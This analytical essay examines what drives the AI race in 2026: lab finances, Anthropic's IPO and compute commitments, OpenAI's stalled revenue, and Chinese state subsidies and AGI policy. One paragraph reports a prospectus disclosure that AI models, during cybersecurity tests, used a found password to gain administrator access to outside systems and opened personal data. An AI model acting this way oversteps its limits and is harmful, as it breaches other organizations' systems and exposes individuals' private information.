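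OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to Mallaby, as retold in *Book review*, the company did so rather hastily after a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. If so, a rival can create race pressure without doing anything. Anthropic had in fact held Claude back. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, later co-wrote a paper that treated this delay as a costly signal of Anthropic's commitment to safety.

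The rumor story comes from a book whose author was closest to the head of a competing lab, so it calls for some caution. But an account from inside OpenAI fits it. According to a press report that Willison (2023) quotes, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days. If OpenAI expected so few users, it was probably not counting on quick revenue from them, and more likely hurried in order to launch before Anthropic. However, staff bets are weak evidence of what the executives expected.

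Google's leaders reacted more to ChatGPT's success than to its technology. Hassabis and his colleagues had long dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force. About five months after the launch, Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime", and that OpenAI and Microsoft, its main backer, had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain into one unit under Hassabis, who discussed the change on The Verge's podcast Decoder. The timing matches the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model. Musk's hostility had put little pressure on DeepMind while OpenAI was far behind, but the pressure rose sharply once DeepMind lost its lead.

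Musk returned to the race as a competitor. In October 2022 he complained to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch", and according to OpenAI's timeline, he started xAI the following March. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that xAI is a for-profit lab and has since merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. Some splits have happened without a quarrel. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues left to start their own company with an investment from Google. Hassabis became Google DeepMind's chairman at the same time.

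### Fear of a rival's power, and profit

OpenAI had no customers or shareholders in 2015. Its founders entered the race because they were afraid of what Google and Hassabis might do with AGI. They feared a company's power, so the pressure on them resembled a government's fear of a foreign rival more than commercial competition, even though everyone involved worked in private organizations. This matters for restraint because a fall in investors' enthusiasm would not have removed the founders' reason to start, whereas a credible outside check on Google's use of AGI might have weakened it.

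Profit became more important as the sums grew. In their September 2017 letter, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not objected earlier to Musk's terms on control. The admission is strong evidence because they made it to the people they were negotiating with. Fortune (2026) quotes trial evidence in which someone at OpenAI wrote of "the billions" and foresaw "a very nasty fight" over a for-profit conversion. But Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had never had any equity in the company.

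The desire for control fits neither category well. Musk demanded a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive, which Altman also wanted. Each could tell himself that he was keeping AGI out of worse hands, but outsiders, and perhaps the two men themselves, would find it difficult to distinguish that motive from wanting power for its own sake.

### Was a government involved?

In the released messages, no government funds OpenAI, buys from it or gives it orders. Altman's "Manhattan Project" was a private nonprofit, and he told Musk that they would of course support all regulation. Governments influenced these decisions mostly by not intervening.

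One important exception came on July 21, 2017, when Musk forwarded Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and listed three steps: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and then a "government project", with question marks for the date. The next passage is blacked out. OpenAI's commentary on the exchange mentions the for-profit step but not the government project, although the email printed below it includes the full list.

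So China's plan did enter the founders' thinking, and at least one of them expected the US government to take part eventually. But the article cannot have caused the move to a for-profit, because Musk and Brockman had discussed it on July 13, and Sutskever's regular update on July 20 already listed designing the new structure as a coming task. Altman also used China in a pitch to US officials that year. Nobody else in the readable parts of the archive gives China as a reason to hurry, and in the 2018 arguments over money the competitor is always Google.

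The public language changed later. In a December 2024 post about a dispute between its founders, OpenAI called it "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI".

The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book objects to the book's statement that rivalry with China made the race among American labs almost impossible to stop. The reviewer, who is unsure whether this is Mallaby's view or Hassabis's, thinks China is little more than a rationalization for a competition that people wanted for less noble reasons. The emails support the reviewer for the years up to 2019. They are much weaker evidence about the period after ChatGPT, when fear of China could have made the race harder to stop even though that fear did not start it.

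## How do investors and rival firms press Western labs now?

In 2018 Musk told OpenAI's team that they needed billions of dollars a year. In 2026 OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Spending this much makes a lab's finances depend on its place in the race. The lab raises money from investors who expect fast growth, signs long contracts for the compute that growth would require, and then has to earn enough revenue to pay for them. If a rival's model is better for even a few months, customers can switch, and investors may hesitate to put in more.

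Anthropic's finances show these steps most clearly, because US law required the company to disclose its finances before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and added third-quarter results on November 2.

### From expected growth to fixed payments

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, above OpenAI's last valuation of $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies wanted to go public first. The first to list would have an advantage in securing chips, data centers and staff, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic listed first, on November 19, and raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue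 Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but it needed to be able to pay for future compute. Its commitments came to $895.4 billion, of which $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments.

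Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year. If the company stopped growing, a year's revenue would not quite cover the commitments due in that year, even before salaries. It could easily survive one such year, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion. But the remaining $825 billion or so in commitments comes due later, and only a much larger company could pay it.

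Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services as of June. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its cloud bill regardless of demand. It now offers discounts to business customers who accept multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. If enough of them agree, a few months with a weaker model than its rivals' will do Anthropic less harm.

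Labs sign such contracts to avoid running short of compute, which would force them to buy more at high prices or turn customers away. Anthropic has underestimated its needs before and had to make short-term purchases, which cost much more. It mainly blames these purchases for its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. A non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' donations also contributed, and without it the company would have made an operating profit. A lab that orders too much compute pays for idle machines, but that can look like the safer mistake while the market is growing this fast.

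In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. How much it spends is therefore partly its own choice, but it would find it hard to cut back while its revenue depends so heavily on its newest models.

### What Anthropic tells investors about competition

Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, though it expects its growth rate to decline over time. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlights two other warnings. Failing to meet certain obligations could put the company in default on others, bring forward debt repayments and endanger its access to compute. The company also links competition to caution, as outside critics do, by warning that its success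 depends largely on having the best frontier models, whose capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also thinks Anthropic is unwilling to slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

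Lawyers write risk warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so they list remote dangers along with likely ones. Anthropic's warnings, which fill about 94 pages, are therefore poor evidence of what its executives worry about from day to day. The payment obligations are much better evidence of pressure on the company, because the contracts bind Anthropic to pay regardless of what its executives worry about.

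### A few months with the weaker model

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed because its models had become less useful relative to competitors'. Users disliked three versions of Opus, one of its main models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. That can explain only part of the slowdown, because Astra came out on September 3, with less than a month of the quarter left, and no company can more than double its sales every quarter for long. OpenAI grew by nearly 50% in the same quarter, from a smaller base.

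OpenAI's annualized revenue (the current pace of sales scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and almost a fifth below its internal forecast. Landymore cites Wall Street Journal reporting in which insiders mostly blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on November 17. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur who had tested the model early, called it almost unusable for really complex tasks. Huxiu puts GPT-6.2's share of API spending (what developers pay to build a model into their own software) at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

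The dates don't quite support the insiders' explanation, because sales had nearly stopped growing about six weeks before GPT-6.2 appeared. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 13.4% in the four weeks around the release of GPT-6 Astra, but only 1.9% between October 2 and November 25. TickerTrends' totals are higher than the figure OpenAI's insiders gave, so its growth rates are more useful than its totals. It looks as though a very successful model increased sales for about a month and the next model did not. If that is typical, a lab can come under pressure soon after a success, even if it has made no mistake.

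Revenue did not fall in either case. But a flat quarter mattered more for OpenAI than it would in most industries, because the company had expected revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year and had planned its spending around that figure.

Price competition has cost less so far. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, roughly a tenth less than it would have risen otherwise. These figures predate November's price cuts.

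A lab can respond to this kind of pressure by selling harder, which does not require faster development, a bigger training run or fewer safety tests. OpenAI responded partly by expanding its partnerships with Amazon's cloud business and the software company Salesforce, and by dropping a plan to stop supplying models to Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

Rival firms also depend on each other. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through its cloud partners, Amazon and Google. Google also rents compute to Anthropic and competes with it for customers. If Anthropic's model is better, Google loses some Gemini sales but earns more from its cloud, so it has less reason to want to win quickly than a company that only sells models.

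### Does it matter who owns the lab?

If labs hurry because they need investors' money, a lab that doesn't have to raise any should feel the least pressure. The table shows what this theory predicts for four types of ownership.

| Lab | Ownership in December 2026 | Main outside funding | Predicted pressure from investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | None of its own | Low |
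| Anthropic | Newly listed; founders hold most ordinary votes | Public shareholders | Medium |
| OpenAI | Private, preparing to list in 2027 | Private investors | High |
| xAI | Part of Musk's company SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders | Depends on Musk |

Google DeepMind partly fits this pattern. When Axios asked Hassabis, who was still running the lab, whether he felt pressed to earn money from sources such as advertising, he said he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions", though OpenAI was already testing ads. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* credits Google's cash for the lab's advantage and notes that Google uses less debt for its AI expansion than the other big cloud companies.

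But Hassabis was talking about how to make money from AI, and his answer doesn't show that Google develops its models any more slowly. At the end of 2025, Gemini's progress led OpenAI to declare a "code red" to keep up, and Google could easily afford its half-price launch in November. A rich parent company may protect its own lab from financial pressure while increasing that pressure on other labs. Money also doesn't remove personal ambition. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission.

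Anthropic's outside shareholders have little formal power over it. A trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint most of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' returns against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers the trust a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety. These arrangements make it hard for impatient shareholders to replace the management, but Anthropic must still pay its compute suppliers, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in stock.

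OpenAI fits the prediction best. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the third quarter, and it has to persuade private investors to cover its losses just as its growth has stalled.

xAI is harder to place. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.8 trillion, so xAI now has public shareholders behind it, but Musk entered the AI race out of distrust of Google long before any investor could have asked him to. SpaceX also supplies compute to Anthropic, and so profits from a competitor's growth.

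Release dates offer a rough test of whether financial security slows a lab down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 75 days apart, and the gap would have been shorter if it had not shelved a version planned for October after safety tests, as Reuters reported in September. Google released a cheaper model in August and Gemini 4 Carbon about three months later, in November, so its financial security does not seem to have made it much slower. Anthropic released its new Fable model in November too. That all three labs released models in the same month suggests that competition for customers affects their schedules more than ownership does. However, the sample is very small, and release dates do not show how much training or testing came before.

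### Have investors slowed anyone down?

Investors have recently become more cautious about AI. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Shares fell again on December 4. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised* (2026) connects a sell-off in Asia that day with OpenAI's missed forecast, and notes that OpenAI is a major customer of the chip maker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle.

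Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) gives several reasons for the November fall. Investors doubted that AI companies could finance their plans and that the spending would pay off, which are reasons to want less spending. They also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. An investor with that worry wants construction to continue, so the fall reflected both a desire for less spending and a fear of slower construction.

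OpenAI is the clearest case of investors holding a lab back. The company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by November 6 it had raised only about $11 billion. Even so, it forecast most recently that it would use up $40 billion in 2027, only $5 billion less than this year. According to Huxiu, this is because competition is too fierce for OpenAI to slow its expansion easily.

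Anthropic had no such difficulty when it sold its shares two weeks after the November 5 fall. The shares dropped below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they stood about 45% above it, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Investors thus became stricter with the lab that had fallen behind but remained generous to the leader. This may well reduce how much labs can spend in total, but it also makes leading more valuable, and that kind of prize drives the labs in Gan's model to hurry.

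A general loss of investor confidence would be a stronger brake, especially if it reached the cloud companies that own the data centers. The four biggest spenders have announced $650 billion in spending for 2026, nearly ten times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. They can pay for much of it from their other businesses, so they are less exposed than the labs to a bad month in the markets. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that even Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

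### Would customers and investors punish carelessness?

Some people would reply that the market already rewards caution, because customers pay for reliable products and investors lose money when a company causes an accident. The reception of GPT-6.2 supports the point about customers. On the day of its release, Altman said the model was very smart but admitted that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make it easier to use and work with. Customers did not reward raw capability, and OpenAI might have done better to wait.

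But customers can only punish faults they notice. A model that is awkward to work with loses sales within days, whereas one that hides its aims during testing, or helps a stranger plan an attack, may still do a customer's accounts very well. A lab can also respond to complaints by rushing out a replacement.

Investors' response to safety incidents is harder to judge, since no lab has yet had a disaster large enough to test it. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own. Less than a month later, investors bought $81 billion of its shares. The valuation was at the low end of what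 analysts had expected, but the company's slowing growth and a falling market might have led to that anyway.

A company worth $1.5 trillion has a lot to lose from an accident, so its owners have good reason to insist on precautions against ordinary ones. Their incentive is weaker for the worst accidents. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so most of the losses would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

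## How does the Chinese state push AI development?

The Chinese state mostly pushes AI development by making AI cheaper to develop and by finding buyers for it. An AI start-up in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, can get the city government to pay up to 60% of its compute bill. The state's published targets cover how widely people use AI and how much compute the country has, but seldom how good a lab's next model should be.

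Cheap compute counts as race pressure only when officials hand it out, or companies hurry to use it, because a rival might get ahead. Beijing sees the United States as that rival, but many of the local officials who pay the subsidies are competing with neighboring provinces.

### From a national plan to a city's subsidies

In 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. The plan relied largely on existing state money. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that governments across China were already creating an average of 238 venture capital funds a year, and that the plan redirected this system toward AI. Provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies to attract companies. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups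 rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The plan can explain only part of the increase, because it came out in July and much of the money was private.

The State Council's "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 aims for 70% "deep integration" of AI with six areas of the economy and government by 2027, and 90% by 2030, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Officials have a good deal of room to decide what counts as deep integration.

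In March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. In *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026) count 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous plan and four in the one before. They also find that the number of local policies with AI in the title rose from two in 2016 to 235 in 2024 and 584 in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese companies, commissioned the study, but anyone can check these counts against public documents. However, the counts measure attention, and a policy with AI in its title may have little funding.

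Ministries turn the plans into numerical targets. In January 2026 the industry ministry and eight other agencies set targets for manufacturing: three to five general-purpose models in use by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 datasets and 500 demonstration projects. American Affairs treats these figures as signs of what Beijing wants rather than as quotas. Every province has to pursue the policy, but local officials work out the details. These officials win promotion through visible achievements in favored industries during their time in a post, which gives them a personal reason to try hard. They can show a new data center within a few years, though it may take much longer to find out whether anyone needed it.

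Competition with the United States has also led Beijing to relax its rules. After a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, China's internet regulator proposed in April 2023 that AI developers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, which no lab could have done. Scholars objected, the search company Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the regulator issued a softer version in July. Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to a weak economy and to the shock of ChatGPT, which showed China's leaders how far behind their companies were. The regulator was more concerned with political control than with dangerous AI, but the state still accepted less caution to catch up.

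### Announced money and spent money

In June 2026 government agencies were drafting the largest spending plan, a network of linked computing hubs that would cost 2 trillion yuan, according to The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026). *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plan would run for five years and that 80% of the technology would be Chinese.

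Funds and banks hold other large sums. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives about a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. AI-driven robots are one of its main targets.

| Instrument | Amount | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National data center network | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years | A draft plan | Constantin |
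| Bank of China program | 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) | Financing announced in January 2025 | American Affairs |
| National venture capital fund | $138 billion | Size of a fund that also covers other technologies | Chan |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Starting capital, which provinces usually have to match | American Affairs |
| Large-model projects for government bodies and state companies, first half of 2024 | Over 1.3 billion yuan (about $180 million) | Value of contracts | Boullenois and colleagues |

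Only the figure in the last row comes close to measuring money spent, and it is by far the smallest and oldest. Adding the others together would be a mistake, because a single data center may draw on a national fund, a province's matching money and a bank loan that it has to repay.

Even the draft plan is small by industry standards. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $59 billion a year, less than ByteDance alone may spend in 2026 and less than a tenth of what the four biggest American spenders have announced.

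Direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have leveled off or fallen since about 2022, as local governments ran short of money, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND. These figures cover favored industries in general, and AI may have done better than most. Beijing now relies more on mandates, which shift the cost to companies and banks. A company that wants loans or contracts has reason to show that it shares the party's priorities, even when the work is unprofitable. Budgets don't capture this pressure, so it may be growing even as recorded spending falls.

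DiPippo and colleagues are also skeptical of the government's investment funds. They describe corruption, a preference for quick results and rules that require funds to invest locally. Such rules may force a fund to back a mediocre local company when a better one is based elsewhere.

### Vouchers, data centers and state customers

Computing vouchers pay part of a company's bill for renting compute. The National Development and Reform Commission first encouraged them in December 2023, and many cities and provinces now offer them. They typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost and are worth $140,000 to $200,000 each. Shenzhen pays 50% for established companies and up to 60% for start-ups, while Shanghai covers 80% of training fees. Hangzhou has offered single vouchers of up to $1.1 million, and American Affairs puts the city's program at 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) over four years.

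These sums matter to a small company adapting an existing model for hospitals or factories, but much less to a frontier lab. Hangzhou's largest voucher would have covered about half an hour of Anthropic's spending on research and future models in the first half of 2026. Vouchers also don't increase the supply of chips. OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* quotes the analyst Charlie Chai as saying that they help with cost but not with scarcity.

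The state also tries to increase the supply of compute. Since 2022, a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" has directed demand for computing from the rich coastal cities to inland provinces with cheap land and power, through eight hubs and ten clusters of data centers. Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province with no frontier lab, has benefited because it has hydroelectric power and a mild climate. American Affairs expects Guizhou's capacity to reach 190 EFLOPS this year (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second), which it estimates is equivalent to about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI has about four times that capacity at one site in Memphis.

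In September 2026 China's industry ministry set a national target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that the country had 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, 177% more than a year earlier. Capacity has to grow by about 40% a year to reach the target by the end of 2030, far below the current rate. The target is therefore unlikely to make anyone build faster soon, though growth will become harder to sustain as the total rises and if chips remain scarce.

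Government bodies and state-owned companies also buy AI. The agency that supervises the central state-owned companies has told them to adopt it faster. Contracts for large-model projects were worth more than twice as much in the first half of 2024 as in all of 2023. Since January 2026, procurement rules have favored domestic products, including software. This protects Chinese developers from foreign competition, but Boullenois and colleagues note that even state-owned companies are reluctant to pay much for digital services.

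Chinese cities compete for people as well as companies. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) lists policies to attract talent alongside vouchers and subsidies for models. Some cities also offer founders free office space and loan guarantees.

### Provinces that all choose the same industry

If officials win promotion by succeeding in the same few industries, most provinces will choose those industries. Start-ups benefit because they can compare offers from several cities. But the country may end up with more data centers than it can fill, as it earlier built too many solar panel and electric car factories.

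In July 2025, Xi Jinping questioned whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. A month later the State Council launched AI Plus, which every province has to carry out. Officials could take Xi's remark as a reason to hold back or AI Plus as a reason to go ahead, depending on how cautious or ambitious they are.

Beijing has since tried to take more control. It is consolidating government investment funds and cutting redundant local subsidies. One core goal of its new Five-Year Plan is a "unified national market" with common rules for procurement and competition. DiPippo and colleagues point out that governments carried out earlier fund reforms unevenly, and that central control may suppress the local experiments behind some of China's successes. The industry ministry has announced that it can now monitor computing power nationwide, according to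 China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). This should at least make idle data centers easier to find.

Duplication does more harm in AI than in solar panels, because export controls limit the supply of the best chips. In *Full Stack*, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) expect China's industrial policy to speed up its progress in AI, partly through research, talent and subsidized compute. But they credit private companies with most of the growth so far and call the allocation of AI chips among companies inefficient. Frontier labs cannot use chips that sit idle in provincial showpiece projects, so rivalry between provinces can slow the labs even as it speeds up construction.

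### Paying more for Chinese chips

In some cases Beijing knowingly makes AI development more expensive. The most direct example is its limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the commission that had called for an American Manhattan Project for AGI, reports that China's leaders are pressing AI labs to use domestic hardware. The draft plan for a national network would give Chinese technology an 80% share, leaving little room for Nvidia or its American competitor AMD.

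The city of Beijing uses a gentler method, refunding 40% of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30% of the cost of foreign compute. After the refund, a company pays $70 for a job priced at $100 on foreign chips or about $117 on Chinese chips. The higher rate therefore offsets a price premium of up to about 17% for Chinese chips.

The real difference may well be larger. Chan expects individual Chinese AI chips to remain far behind Nvidia's latest ones. China's chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing machines, so they use older equipment in ways that waste more chips and raise costs. Huawei and others connect many weaker chips into large systems, which perform well but use more electricity.

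In return, China becomes harder to cut off from AI chips. Chinese companies sold 41% of the AI chips in their home market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had held at least 90% of that market. American export controls and Chinese policy both contributed to this change, but we can't tell from the sales figures how much each contributed. Chan thinks the American controls persuaded Chinese leaders to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority in the first place.

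*Full Stack* describes how Chinese companies now have to choose between investing in better models and investing in protection against future sanctions. A government that expected someone to win the AI race within a year or two would probably let its labs buy the best chips available. Beijing's policy makes more sense if it expects the competition to last many years. The policy could also be a precaution if Beijing does want to win soon but fears that Washington might cut off the chip supply again at the worst moment.

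### Is Beijing trying to reach AGI first?

Most specialists on Chinese policy think wide use of AI matters more to Beijing than being first to AGI. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology that will boost many industries, and that AGI is not their goal. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the Five-Year Plan in much the same way. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) argues that officials want people to use AI throughout the economy in ways the state can monitor and steer.

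The targets and subsidies support this view. AI Plus does not mention the United States or competition. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for making a model open source, but five times as much for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use. These payments are better evidence than the wording of national plans, because a government that was in a race would have little reason to announce it.

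In its new Five-Year Plan, Beijing promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, though the newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says the term has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017, long before ChatGPT.

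The phrase is weak evidence of a sprint to AGI because it takes up only half a sentence and "explore" is a cautious word. In the same plan, officials promised "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and other technologies that China now has to import, but they expressed no such urgency about AGI.

Jamestown Foundation (2025) makes a better case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. Starting in 2020, the capital and several provinces wrote AGI into their own programs, and the foundation argues that the party-state regards frontier breakthroughs and wide use as two parts of one strategy. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes local AGI initiatives in which researchers expose AI to real-world problems to make it more general. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhipu chief executive Zhang Peng describes a similar idea, in which an AI system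 would continuously act in the world, observe the results and learn from them.

If officials share this idea, a plan to put AI into every factory may also be a plan to reach AGI, and the distinction between deploying AI and advancing the frontier largely disappears. But it is unclear how many officials share it. The local programs raise the same translation problem, and a city that wants money from Beijing has a strong incentive to attach a fashionable label to an ordinary research park.

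Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the Chinese state is pushing for frontier AI. According to ServerNews, China plans clusters of 100,000 AI chips. Companies can serve ordinary users from many smaller sites, so clusters of this size suggest that Beijing wants to be able to train very large models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) mentions public reports that Beijing was considering limits on the export of advanced Chinese models, though the labs' leaders said that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models. If Beijing did restrict these exports, it would be treating frontier models as a strategic asset.

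In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article warning of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. It also warned that AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), quotes Matt Sheehan's judgment that no outlet of such authority in China had used stronger language about this risk. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

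A belief in an intelligence explosion could make Beijing more careful or more competitive. A country loses little by getting AI a year after its rival if AI is like electricity, but it loses much more if the first country to build superintelligence might gain lasting power over the others. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, believing the latter would raise Beijing's enmity. According to American Affairs, the central government has not yet settled on one approach and is supporting several at once. That fits the evidence better than either a sprint to AGI or a lack of interest in it, and the data centers and chip factories that China is building would be useful whether or not it pursues AGI.

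## How much of the competition inside China is commercial?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a fortune with the hedge fund High-Flyer and funded the lab himself, without outside investors, until 2026. *China and the US are Running a Different AI Race*, from the newsletter aiproem, cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent more than $500 million on the research and development behind its R1 model. Because Liang funded the lab, investors could not pressure it to move faster, and officials had little funding to withdraw. In this respect DeepSeek resembled OpenAI in 2015, and like OpenAI, it eventually needed more money for compute.

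### Who pays for the labs

DeepSeek completed its first funding round in June 2026 and raised twice as much in October, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put about 20 billion yuan into the first round, according to figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* that 毕 (2026) relays in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光*.

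| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| National AI fund | About 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Share from all state investors | 2% | 27% |

State investors have provided about 19% of the money over both rounds, and technology companies about 42%. The state investors in the second round included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two large securities firms. A telecom company may well invest to earn a return or to get a good model for its own customers, so its stake doesn't prove that Beijing ordered the investment. But the party controls the top appointments at such companies, so it could use their stakes later.

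These stakes carry little formal power for now. Second-round investors have no votes and invested through a holding vehicle that owns about 17% of DeepSeek. If the state investors' share of the vehicle matches their share of the money, they own roughly 5% of the company through it. First-round investors also had to give up their votes, and had to promise not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed earlier. The national AI fund, which contributed very little, was the only investor in that round that did not have to accept Liang's terms.

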